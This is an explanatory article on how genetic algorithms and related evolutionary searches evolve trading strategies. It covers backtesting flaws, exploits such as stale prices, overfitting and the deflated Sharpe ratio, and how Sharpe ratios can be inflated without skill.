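# Genetic algorithms that evolve trading strategies, and why they find exploits

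## How does a genetic algorithm evolve a trading strategy?

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and creates new candidates by combining the better ones and making small random changes. In finance, the candidates are trading strategies, and the score is usually the profit each strategy makes in a test. Researchers have run these searches on recorded stock prices since the 1990s, and later in simulated markets where programmed traders set the price. Some of the highest-scoring strategies made their money from things nobody had meant to reward, such as a gap in the test or the fixed behavior of the simulated traders. In a few simulations, the highest-scoring strategy was a form of market manipulation.

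Computer scientists first tried to breed programs in the late 1950s, with poor results. In *Genetic Algorithms*, John Holland blames the poor results on relying on mutation and neglecting mating, which lets offspring combine groups of genes from two parents. By the mid-1960s he had a technique that used both. In 1992 John Koza extended it from strings of symbols to small programs, an approach called genetic programming.

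### The loop

A genetic algorithm first encodes each trading strategy as a genome, a form that a program can cut up and recombine. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) uses a very simple genome, a list of 800 actions, each of which is to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A simulated trader carries out the actions in order at fixed intervals.

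The first population is random. Mizuta draws 10,000 genomes, with every action equally likely to be any of the three. Nearly all of them are bad strategies, but the next step works as long as some are less bad than others. The program tests each genome and records its fitness, the number it uses to rank the candidates.

Selection then determines which genomes reproduce. In the textbook version, a genome's chance of being selected is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness, so twice the profit means twice the chance. This formula doesn't work when scores are negative, as trading profits often are, but selecting by rank avoids the problem. Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, pick two parents at random, giving higher-ranked genomes better odds. Mizuta picks parents at random from the best 400 genomes.

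Crossover joins part of one parent to part of the other. In Holland's version, the program lines up two strings, picks a cut point at random, and swaps the parts to the left of it, which yields two children. A string of six symbols has five places to cut, so two neighbouring symbols stay together four times out of five, while the first and last are always separated. A purchase and a sale that are profitable only as a pair are therefore more likely to stay together through crossover if they are close to each other in the list.

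Mutation changes some symbols at random. Holland gives a rate of roughly one in 10,000 and treats mutation mainly as insurance against all members of the population becoming alike. Mizuta's rate is far higher. Each action in every genome outside the top 400 has a one-in-five chance of being redrawn at random, which comes to about 160 actions per genome per generation. A good genome would not last long at that rate, but the top 400 pass into the next generation unchanged, a practice programmers call elitism.

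The loop repeats until it meets a stopping rule. Mizuta stops after 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulation runs. Allen and Karjalainen stop after 50 generations, or sooner if 25 pass without a better result on a separate period of price data that isn't used to choose the parents.

### One generation by hand

Take a share whose price at six successive moments is 100, 98, 101, 105, 103 and 99. At each moment a strategy may buy one share, sell one or do nothing, and whatever it holds at the end counts at a closing price of 102. It may also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, so that a fall in the price brings a profit. Six actions with three options each make 729 possible genomes. Here are four of them (B for buy, S for sell, a dash for nothing):

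| Genome | 100 | 98 | 101 | 105 | 103 | 99 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | B | – | S | S | – | B | 7 |
| X | – | B | – | B | S | – | 2 |
| Y | S | – | B | – | B | S | −5 |
| Z | – | S | – | S | B | B | 1 |

W buys two shares for 100 and 99 and sells them for 101 and 105, so it gains 7. X buys two shares for 98 and 105, sells one for 103, and still holds one worth 102, so it gains 2.

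W and X rank highest, so they breed, and their children replace Y and Z. Suppose the program swaps the parents' second and third actions:

| Child | 100 | 98 | 101 | 105 | 103 | 99 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W with X's segment | B | B | – | S | – | B | 12 |
| X with W's segment | – | – | S | B | S | – | −3 |

The better child keeps W's good trades at 100, 105 and 99, gains X's purchase at 98, and loses W's poor sale at 101. The other child gets the remaining trades. The total profit is still 9, since the parents made 7 and 2 and the children make 12 and −3, but crossover has gathered the profit into one genome, where selection can act on it.

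A mutation then changes the better child's fifth action from nothing to a sale at 103, which raises its profit to 13. A mutation that turned the sale at 105 into a purchase would instead have lowered the profit to 6. With W and X kept unchanged, the new population's profits are 7, 2, 13 and −3. The average has risen from 1.25 to 4.75 and the best from 7 to 13. The best of all 729 possible genomes earns 14 and differs from the mutated child by one action.

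The ranking depends on the scoring formula. If the formula subtracts a transaction cost of 2 per trade, the order at the top reverses. The former leader makes six trades, so its profit falls to 2, while the mutated child keeps 3 and the child without the mutation keeps 4.

### Rule trees and network weights

A fixed list of actions covers only one stretch of trading, and Mizuta accepts that nobody could test his list on new data. A strategy has to respond to prices if it is to trade on new ones. Allen and Karjalainen therefore use genetic programming, with rules stored as trees. One simple tree has "less than" at the top and two branches below it, one for the average closing price over the past 50 days and one for today's closing price. If the average is below today's price, the rule signals buy; otherwise, sell. Another tree compares today's price with the highest close of the past 30 days.

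Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent tree with a branch from the other. If the first parent has "and" at the top with the 50-day rule on one side, putting the 30-day rule on the other side gives a child that signals buy only when both conditions hold. The program replaces a true-or-false branch only with another true-or-false branch, so every child is a valid rule. Mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one. The trees can grow to 100 nodes and ten levels, though Allen and Karjalainen found a lot of duplicated material in them, and some complicated-looking rules behaved like very simple ones.

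A genome can also be a list of real numbers, such as the weights of a small neural network. *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments* (Dewhurst, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 383 weights. Its inputs are the latest changes in the price, in the volume of waiting orders and in its own cash, shares and profit. Its output is an order to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. To produce new networks, the program draws 17 at random and ranks them by profit. It keeps one (the best with probability one half, the runner-up with probability one quarter, and so on down) and replaces the other 16 with copies of it, adding a small random amount to each weight. There is no crossover, so the method lacks the mating step of Holland's genetic algorithm.

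Further from the original still is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, use it to tune the 530 weights of a network that decides each day how much to buy and how much to sell. CMA-ES is a relative of the genetic algorithm and not the same thing. It never pairs off parents. It keeps a bell-shaped cloud of probability over the space of possible weights and moves the cloud towards better scores. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the sampling step as

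x ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

where x is a new candidate, m is the centre of the cloud, σ (the step size) sets its overall width, and N(0, C) is a random draw from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix C gives the cloud its shape and tilt. Each generation the program draws a batch of candidates, scores them, and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, with the heaviest weights on the highest ranks. It then adjusts σ and C in the light of the steps that succeeded. In the standard version all the old candidates go, so there is no elitism.

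### What the method offers, and what it does not guarantee

Profit is hard to maximise with methods that follow a gradient, the local slope of the score, because it often changes in jumps. Lengthening a moving average from 50 days to 51 often has no effect until, on some day, the signal flips and the profit jumps. An evolutionary search doesn't need a slope, only the score itself. Allen and Karjalainen add a reason specific to trading rules. In a conventional search, the researcher first decides the form of the rule and then tunes its numbers. Genetic programming searches for both together, which makes the choice of rules to test less arbitrary. The drawback is computing time, since the program has to score every candidate, and a general-purpose search can be less efficient than a specialised one on a well-understood problem.

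The search is not guaranteed to find the best strategy. Rudolph proves in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that the textbook algorithm, without elitism, never settles on the global optimum. Mutation can turn any population into any other with nonzero probability, so the algorithm repeatedly loses the best genome and finds it again. If the program stores a copy of the best genome found so far, the probability that it holds the optimum approaches one, but only as the number of generations grows without limit.

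Real searches test only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies. A list of 800 three-way choices has about 10^381 possible versions, and Mizuta's program scores at most 15 million of them. Hansen does not make finding the global optimum a goal for CMA-ES because he considers it often neither feasible nor relevant in practice. It is therefore safest to read a reported "optimal strategy" as the best one the search reached under one scoring rule. Similarly, when a search finds no undesirable strategies, there may still be a more profitable but undesirable one that it never reached.

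### Order books and price impact

Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq match trades through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy, called bids, and offers to sell, called asks. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the highest bid is $585.33, for 18 shares, and the lowest ask is $585.94, for 200. The gap between them, 61 cents, is the spread, and their average, $585.635, is the mid price. A trader can place a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept and may have to wait in the book, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best available price.

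Suppose a trader sends a market order to buy 400 shares. The order buys the 200 shares offered at $585.94 and the 200 offered at $585.98. The lowest remaining ask is $586.10, so the mid price has risen by 8 cents. The change in price that a trade causes is called price impact. Impact is permanent if it lasts and transient if it fades, for instance because new sell orders refill the book.

Suppose the same trader sells the 400 shares back before anyone else acts. Buyers are bidding for few shares at each price, so the order fills at prices down to $585.01, for an average of about $585.07 against the $585.96 paid. The trader has completed a round trip, a sequence of trades that ends with the holdings it began with, and has lost about $355. The purchase pushed the price up, but the trader could have profited only if someone else had then bought at the higher price.

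These losses are a cost of trading, just as fees are. Allen and Karjalainen start with a cost of 0.25% of the price on each purchase or sale, and note that most investors probably face higher costs, including market impact, than the best-placed traders do.

### Backtests and artificial markets

A backtest runs a strategy against recorded prices, which the strategy's own trades do not change. Balch and colleagues point out that the simplest backtests fill every order at the mid price or the last traded price. Under that assumption, the round trip above would have cost nothing. More careful backtests fill orders at the bid or the ask and add a formula for price impact. Even then, the other traders in the record cannot respond to the strategy's trades, so a learning strategy may come to depend on sequences of prices that would never have occurred if they could respond.

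In an artificial market, programmed traders set the price, so a strategy's trades can move it. Mizuta uses 900 such traders, which send orders to a simulated order book. Zhou and colleagues use 20,000 and replace the order book with a formula. The percentage price change grows with the square root of net demand, so an imbalance four times as large moves the price twice as far. Balch and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure the simulated market is realistic.

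Including price impact in the backtest changes the search problem. In the worked example, each action added a fixed amount to the profit regardless of the other five, so one could write down the best genome without a search, by buying at every price below 102 and selling at every price above it. Once trades move the price, a purchase affects the price of later sales, and a purchase that loses money by itself can earn it back through those sales. Holland calls such problems nonlinear, and he based his case for the genetic algorithm partly on its ability to handle them. No search can find a way to profit from pushing the price in a backtest without price impact, because no such profit exists there. Mizuta makes this argument and runs the same genetic algorithm with and without price impact to compare the two settings.

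### Manipulation, exploits and specification gaming

Market manipulation is trading, or placing orders, so as to create an artificial price and profit from it. Many countries prohibit it.

An exploit is a strategy whose score depends on a feature of the test, the opponents or the market that the designer did not mean to reward. One example is a strategy that trades hundreds of times a day at a mid price no real trader could get. Most exploits are legal, and manipulation that a designer asked for would not be an exploit.

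Specification gaming is the broader machine-learning term for behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while missing what its designer intended.

Holland describes an early case in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod, working with Stephanie Forrest, tested whether a genetic algorithm could discover "tit for tat" in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate with the other or to defect. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each genome was a string of 64 bits, one for every possible history of the last three rounds, and its fitness depended only on its average payoff. The algorithm quickly found tit for tat, and then found a strategy that scored higher by repeatedly defecting against players who would cooperate regardless and returning to tit for tat against the rest.

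## What have genetic algorithms found in historical prices?

Axelrod's genetic algorithm did well by taking advantage of the other players. A backtest has only a record of prices and no other players, so a strategy can score well only by fitting some pattern in that record. A few of the patterns that genetic algorithms have found were regular enough that a trader could probably have used them at the time. Others were accidents that did not recur, or side effects of how data vendors compile an index or a price quote.

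### Rule trees on the S&P 500

Allen and Karjalainen ran their search on the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large American companies, using daily closing values from 1928 to 1995. Each day, a rule tree puts all the money either in the index or in Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt. A rule's fitness is its return after trading costs minus the return from buying the index on the first day and holding it until the last, so a rule that never sells scores zero.

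A search scored on past prices will fit random noise as well as real regularities. This is called overfitting, and the usual defence is to hold some data back. Allen and Karjalainen split the record into three parts. They used a five-year training period to score fitness. After each generation, the program tried the best rule on the next two years, the selection period, and saved it if it beat every rule saved before. When the search stopped, they evaluated the last saved rule on the test period, which ran from the end of the selection period to 1995. They repeated this for ten training periods, starting every five years from 1929 to 1974, so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice of years. They did ten runs for each training period, each starting from a new random population of 500 trees.

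The 100 runs produced 89 rules. In the other 11, no rule beat buy-and-hold in the selection period. With a cost of 0.25% on each purchase or sale, the rules trailed buy-and-hold by an average of 2.05% a year in the test periods. On average, they trailed in nine of the ten test periods and led by only 0.14% a year in the tenth. Only 17 of the 89 rules beat the index. These figures slightly overstate the rules' performance relative to buy-and-hold because the index leaves out dividends. A buy-and-hold investor collects all of them, while the rules were in the market on only 57% of days.

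The rules did have some ability to forecast, though. On days when they held the index it rose by an average of 0.060%, and on days when they were out it fell by 0.011%. The gap is about seven basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), and it was statistically significant for 36 of the 89 rules. It also depended on the trading cost that Allen and Karjalainen built into the search:

| Cost per purchase or sale | Rules found | Trades per year | Gap between "in" and "out" days | Return relative to buy-and-hold, per year |
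|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 18 | 8.9 basis points | −1.02% |
| 0.25% | 89 | 3.8 | 7.1 basis points | −2.05% |
| 0.5% | 73 | 1.4 | 4.5 basis points | −2.36% |

When trading costs were low, the genetic algorithm found rules that traded often and forecast better. At a trading cost of 0.25%, most of the rules behaved like a comparison of today's price with its 250-day average. At 0.1%, about half used much shorter trends. One of these compared yesterday's price with a moving average whose length changed with the market. The average covered three or four days in a slump and 16 days when the price was 10% above its 250-day average, so the rule bought quickly after a fall and more slowly when prices were high.

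The index was also less volatile on the days when the rules called for holding it, with a daily standard deviation of 0.74% against 0.96% on other days, although the fitness formula did not reward low volatility. Allen and Karjalainen suggest that when volatility is higher than expected, investors demand a higher future return, which lowers the current price. Falling prices and high volatility would then occur together, so a rule that sells after a fall would avoid some of both.

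An investor might accept a lower return in exchange for less risk. *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets* (2001) therefore compared the rules with buy-and-hold after adjusting for risk. The adjustment improved the rules' relative performance, but they still did not significantly beat buy-and-hold.

Dworkis and Huang (2008), in *Genetic Algorithms and Investment Strategy Development*, tested whether the search was too weak to find anything by giving the algorithm the next day's price as an input. Within ten generations, a population of 100 had found the obvious rule, which is to hold whenever tomorrow's price is higher than today's. A perfect signal is much easier to find than a faint one, so this rules out a broken program but doesn't show that the search could find a faint signal. Dworkis and Huang then repeated the S&P 500 experiment on data from 1954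 to 2002 and again found no profit over buy-and-hold. The replication is not fully independent, because they were students working under Allen and used his model.

They also tested the Shanghai A-share index, thinking a younger market might be easier to beat. The rules trailed buy-and-hold by 22% to 30% a year. During the test period, 2005 to 2007, holding the index gained more than 40% a year, and any rule that spent time in cash missed part of the rise. Three years of one boom are weak evidence about whether Chinese share prices were predictable.

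### The one-day delay

To find out where the forecasting ability came from, Allen and Karjalainen took the best rules, chosen with hindsight, from eight of the training periods and reran them with every trade delayed by one day. A rule that read today's closing price now traded at tomorrow's close instead of today's. The gap between returns on "in" and "out" days fell from seven basis points to two, and for rules evolved at the 0.1% cost, it disappeared.

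Most of the forecasting ability therefore lasted a single day. Daily returns on the index had positive serial correlation, meaning that a rise today made a rise tomorrow slightly more likely. A rule that buys at the close after a rise can profit from the next day's gain, which would be missed by waiting a day to buy. The genetic algorithm had in effect rediscovered a correlation that economists had known about since the 1960s.

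Serial correlation in an index can come from stale prices. Suppose shares that trade all day make up 80% of an index's value, and shares that last traded at noon make up the other 20%. At three o'clock, good news makes every company worth 1% more. The busy shares rise at once, but the quiet ones stay at their noon prices until somebody trades them the next morning. The index goes up 0.8% that day and 0.2% the next. After enough days like this, its returns show positive serial correlation, although each piece of news changed the companies' values only once and without warning.

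Suppose good news arrives in the afternoon, but some shares in an index haven't traded since noon. The closing index still uses their noon prices, so it rises another 0.2% the next day when they trade again. A backtest of a rule that buys the index at today's close will record that rise as profit. A real trader would have had to buy those shares at their noon prices, and no owner who had heard the news would sell at those prices. The rule is an exploit because its score depends on this flaw in the index.

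Pereira (1999), in *Forecasting Ability But No Profitability*, looked for this problem in Australia. The All Ordinaries index covered more than 300 companies, many of them small and thinly traded, and the correlation between one day's return and the next was about 0.12. Pereira used a genetic algorithm with fixed-length genomes of 20 or 23 bits, which set the numbers in familiar trading rules. Trained on data from 1982 to 1989, the algorithm selected two rules. One buys when the price rises 0.64% above its 14-day average and sells when it falls the same distance below. The other buys when the price rises 0.21% above its nine-day high and sells when it falls a similar distance below its nine-day low.

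Both rules returned about 36% a year in training. From 1990 to 1997 they returned about 11% a year, beating a benchmark with the same proportions of shares and safe assets by 2.45% and 2.91% a year. When trades were made one day late, the advantage shrank to 0.57% and 0.39%. Each rule's break-even trading cost fell from between 0.5% and 0.6% per trade to less than 0.3%, and Pereira thought most institutions probably paid more than that once taxes and spreads were included. The profits also faded over the period. The moving-average rule beat its benchmark by 5.9% a year in 1990–91 but trailed it by 3.4% a year in 1996–97.

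A one-day delay in trading removes the false profit from stale prices, but it would also remove the profit from a genuine one-day trend that a quick trader could have caught. The American and Australian results could reflect either kind of profit, or both. Telling them apart would require testing the rules on something people could buy at the recorded price, such as a heavily traded futures contract.

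### Profits in the currency market

The same method gave a different result for major currencies, which trade so heavily that stale prices should matter much less. In *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997) followed Allen and Karjalainen's procedure closely, including the separate selection period. They evolved rules on exchange rates from 1975 to 1980 and tested them from 1981 to October 1995. A trader following a rule always holds one currency of the pair and owes the other, so the return includes the difference between the two interest rates. They did not compare the rules with buy-and-hold, because exchange rates have no dependable upward trend. They charged 0.05% for each round trip, a realistic figure for a large institution at the time.

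| Exchange rate | Average excess return per year, 1981–95 | Rules that made a profit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar / German mark | 6.05% | 96 |
| German mark / yen | 4.10% | 85 |
| Dollar / yen | 2.34% | 65 |
| Dollar / pound | 2.28% | 85 |
| Dollar / Swiss franc | 1.42% | 84 |
| Pound / Swiss franc | 1.02% | 89 |

These returns come from almost 15 years of data that the search had not used, and two further checks are evidence against luck. In one, Neely and colleagues applied the rules evolved on the dollar and the mark to the other five exchange rates. Average returns on those five rose from 2.23% to 3.76% a year, which is hard to explain if the rules had only fitted accidents in the mark's history. The five results aren't independent, though, since most currencies tend to rise and fall against the dollar together.

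The other check used artificial price histories. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the dollar–mark rate and redrew its random part 400 times, which preserves the patterns in the model and destroys any others. On histories with no pattern, ten of the evolved rules lost an average of 0.6% a year. For nine of the ten, at most 3% of the histories gave a return as high as the real data had. Adding short-term serial correlation to the model raised the average return only to about 0.57%, roughly a ninth of what the rules had earned on the real data. Serial correlation therefore explains little of the profit in the dollar and the mark, although it explains most of the forecasting ability in the S&P 500.

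Pereira objects to studies of this kind because nobody could have used genetic programming to choose a trading rule in 1981, when it did not yet exist. The objection is weaker for rules that someone could have thought of without a computer, and some of the profitable rules were very simple. The third most profitable dollar–mark rule, a tree with 71 nodes, reduced to holding marks whenever the exchange rate on both of the last two days was above its 250-day average, which a trader could have applied by hand.

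The profits did not last. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2009) tested rules from earlier studies on the years after those studies ended. They concluded that the currency profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine and not just a product of searching through data. By the early 1990s, however, the two best-known families of rules, moving averages and filter rules (buy after a rise of a given percentage from a low, sell after a similar fall from a high), were no longer profitable. Returns to less familiar rules had also declined, though probably not to zero, and exchange rates are too volatile for the remainder to be measured precisely. The decline is consistent with traders having learned about the patterns and competed the profits away. Even a strategy that succeeds when properly tested on held-out data can therefore fail later because the market has changed.

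### Trading within the day

In *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, Neely and Weller (1999) repeated the search on half-hourly quotes for 1996, because most currency dealers who use charts trade many times a day and close their positions by evening. They trained rules on February and March, selected them on April and May, and tested them on the rest of the year.

With no trading costs, rules for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc earned around 130% a year in the test period, and rules for the mark earned 67%. But the rules traded about once an hour, and a cost of roughly one basis point per trade eliminated the profit. Neely and Weller put the real cost for a large institution at 2 to 2.5 basis points.

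When the search included a trading cost of two basis points, the new rules traded far less and broke even at costs of 2.1 to 3.3 basis points, close to the actual cost. A simple linear forecast, which predicts the next exchange rate from the last few, did better. For the mark, it apparently broke even at a cost of 24 basis points, although it made only 37 trades in the seven-month test period.

These backtests let the strategies trade at the mid price at any hour, including on weekends. Few dealers are active on a Sunday, so trading then is likely to cost much more than the quotes suggest. Neely and Weller reran the tests, allowing trades only in the twelve busiest hours of each weekday. Profits from the linear forecasts no longer covered realistic trading costs for any currency. Profits from the evolved rules didn't either, except for a small group of rules for the pound, which traded so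 rarely that Neely and Weller advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

Testing on held-out data could not have exposed this problem. The weekend quotes from June to December had the same defect as those from February to May, so a strategy that depended on them scored well in both periods.

The pattern was real, however. Half-hourly price changes tended to reverse, and the correlation between one change and the next was about −0.14 for the mark. Neely and Weller calculated that gaps in trading could account for only about −0.000007 of this. A dealer who sets prices could use the pattern to quote better ones, but an outsider could not make money from it after paying the dealer's spread.

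### The best of many

Seventeen of Allen and Karjalainen's rules beat the index. If they had published only those, readers would have seen only winning rules, each with a test record of at least 14 years. That would have been selection bias, which arises when people judge a result without counting the failures discarded to get it. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) complain in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* that researchers and investors tend to report only their successes, and that expectations become too optimistic if nobody accounts for the number of attempts.

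A genetic algorithm discards poorly performing rules thousands of times per run. In the currency study, the dollar–mark rule that did best in the selection period was one of only four in 100 that lost money afterwards. It lost 2.7% a year and made 456 trades, against an average of 107. Neely and colleagues reduced the problem by charging the rules four times the test-period trading cost during the search. With the higher charge, 99 rules out of 100 were profitable instead of 96, and the worst lost 0.55% a year.

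Bailey and López de Prado's formula gives the size of the effect for strategies with no skill at all. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over a limited period its measured ratio will be somewhat above or below that. Among N independent strategies of this kind, the expected value of the best measured ratio is approximately

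σ × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured ratios across the strategies, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, one draw in N exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) on average.

For 1,000 strategies, the first Φ⁻¹ term is 3.09 standard deviations, the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, and the second is 3.38. Their average, weighted by 0.423 and 0.577, is 3.26. If the strategies have no skill, an annual Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.447. Multiplying 3.26 by 0.447 gives an expected Sharpe ratio of just over 1.45 for the best of the 1,000. Neely and colleagues give the usual figure for the S&P 500 as about 0.3.

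The number grows slowly with the number of strategies:

| Independent skill-less strategies | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 |
| 25,500 | 1.83 |

The last row uses the number of trees that Allen and Karjalainen's program scores in one full run. A longer record helps more than a shorter list of candidates. With 20 years of data instead of five, the best of 1,000 candidates would show only about 0.73.

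### Counting the trials in an evolved population

An evolved population is not a set of independent trials, and the formula can be wrong about it in either direction.

The effective number of trials is smaller than the number of candidates scored, because many candidates make similar trades. A child that differs from its parent in one branch makes mostly the same trades, so scoring both is closer to one trial than to two. Separate runs can also produce similar rules. Neely and colleagues started each run from a new random population, yet only 87 of their 100 dollar–mark rules were distinct, and most of the time at least 90% of the 100 gave the same signal.

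But a genetic algorithm uses each generation's scores to decide what to try next, unlike independent draws. For example, a strategy could be a list of 800 actions on recorded prices, where each action can gain a dollar, lose a dollar or do nothing. The profits of random lists have a standard deviation of about $23. The best of 15 million random lists should earn about 5.4 standard deviations, or $124, while the best possible list earns $800. A search that keeps its best lists and recombines them can go well past $124 with the same number of tests, and all of that profit is overfitting. Applying the formula for independent draws to the number of candidates may therefore give too low a threshold.

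A better way to set the threshold is to repeat the entire search many times on artificial prices that contain no pattern, and record the best score each time. This measures how much the particular algorithm can overfit, and nobody has to decide what counts as a trial. Neely and colleagues used a less demanding method, running only their finished rules on the artificial histories. One of their search runs took about two hours on the computers of the day, so 1,000 repetitions would have taken nearly three months.

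### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado turn the expected best score into a test. The deflated Sharpe ratio asks whether a strategy's measured ratio is higher than luck and selection would explain, given the length of the record and the shape of the returns:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) SR²)]

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the expected highest Sharpe ratio among N strategies with no skill, and T is the number of returns. Both ratios are per period, so with daily returns an annual ratio has to be divided by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme gains or losses are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis each make a measured ratio less reliable, and the denominator adjusts for this.

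Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 1,250 trading days, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy tried, SR₀ is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is above 99.99%. With the same returns, the deflated ratio is 99.8% if the strategy was the best of ten independent trials, 89% if it was the best of 1,000, and 65% if it was the best of 25,500. The last two fall short of the 95% that researchers usually ask for.

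The answer is therefore only as reliable as the count of trials, which outsiders can seldom check and which is not clearly defined for an evolved population. The count should include abandoned runs and earlier versions of the program, and it rises just as fast when a large language model writes the candidates. The correction for skewness and kurtosis is also limited because it can use only losses in the record, so a strategy that risks a rare crash looks safe until one happens.

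The percentage is one minus a p-value, so it measures how unusual the score would be for a strategy whose true ratio was SR₀. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter on testing strategies, treats it as the probability that a strategy has genuine skill, but calculating that probability also requires knowing how common skilful strategies are.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another method checks the selection process without a formula for luck. The analyst collects the returns of every strategy tried and cuts the period into an even number of blocks, say 16. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16. For each, the analyst finds the strategy that did best in those eight blocks and looks up its rank in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median in the other eight. If performance in one half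 doesn't predict performance in the other, that happens about half the time. *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting a strategy when the probability is above 5%, a threshold it credits to Bailey and colleagues.

The method needs the returns of every strategy tried, so it can't be used on a published backtest that reports only the winner. It also compares strategies only with each other. If every strategy loses money but one always loses slightly less than the rest, that one will rank first in every split and the measured probability of overfitting will be zero.

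The method is harder to apply to genetic algorithms because it assumes that the strategies existed before anyone split the data. If a population has evolved on all 16 blocks, each candidate already fits the blocks that are supposed to test it, and the winner will tend to rank well there even if it is worthless on new prices. To avoid this, the analyst would have to evolve a new population for each split. At two hours a run, 12,870 splits would have taken almost three years on the computers that Neely and colleagues used. A single test period that the search never sees takes far less computing, but it works only once, because a researcher who looks at the result, changes the settings and runs the search again is using the test period to select strategies.

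Allen and Karjalainen's own work suggests how much such choices can matter. Neely and colleagues cite a 1995 draft in which the two reported rules that beat buy-and-hold after costs between 1970 and 1989. The version published in 1999, which used ten training periods, found no consistent profit.

None of these statistical checks tests whether the trades were possible. If a backtest fills orders at stale prices or weekend quotes, it does so in all 16 blocks, and a strategy that profits from the flaw will rank near the top in every split.

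## How can a strategy score well without trading well?

A backtest will give misleading results, however much data it uses, if it fills orders at impossible prices, simulates trading unrealistically in other ways, or uses a flawed scoring formula.

### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

Suppose a fund's returns above the risk-free rate in four quarters are 2%, 3%, 2% and 13%. They average 5% with a standard deviation of 4.6%, so the Sharpe ratio is 1.08 per quarter. If the manager had thrown away ten percentage points of the last gain, the average would have halved to 2.5%, but the standard deviation would have dropped to 0.5%, raising the Sharpe ratio to 5. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) proposes a replacement for the ratio to fix this defect.

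The standard deviation counts an unusually large gain as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the coming year. Buying those firms and selling the others short never loses money. Yet on American data for 1981 to 1999, the strategy has a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 across all industries, and about 2.5 for utilities alone.

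A trader can raise the Sharpe ratio without a forecast by selling possible gains to other traders instead of throwing them away. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, the strike, and a put option gives its buyer the right to sell at one. A trader who owns an index and sells calls on it gives up some of the gains above the strike in return for a fee now. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate the effect for an index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%. Holding the index alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.84 calls per unit of the index, with a strike 1% above the starting price, raises it to 0.731. Selling calls with a strike 12% above the starting price and puts with a strike 12% below raises it to 0.743, and no set of options on the index can raise it above 0.748.

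The portfolio with both kinds of option loses heavily in a crash because it sells 2.58 puts per unit of the index. If the index falls from 100 to 78, the holder loses 22 on the index and another 25.80 on the puts, before counting the fees.

Goetzmann and colleagues calculated these ratios from known probabilities, so a longer backtest would not correct them. A short backtest adds another error, because the crash may not happen in it. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in most months but has a 1 in 50 chance each month of losing 60% instead. It loses about 0.2% a month on average, but the chance that a 36-month test contains no loss is 0.98³⁶, or 48%. Such a test would show a total gain of 43% and, because the returns never vary, an infinite Sharpe ratio. A search that tried ten such strategies with independent crashes would almost certainly find at least one that showed no loss. A ten-year test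 would lower each strategy's chance of showing no loss to 9%.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Its manager reportedly said the fund would make 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and lose money only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. Its strategy appears to have included selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

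Vovk (2011), in *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio*, shows that a strategy can have a very high Sharpe ratio even after losing all of an investor's money. For example, a strategy that gains 20% a month for 99 months and loses everything in the hundredth has an average monthly return of 18.8% and a standard deviation of 11.9%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is almost 1.6.

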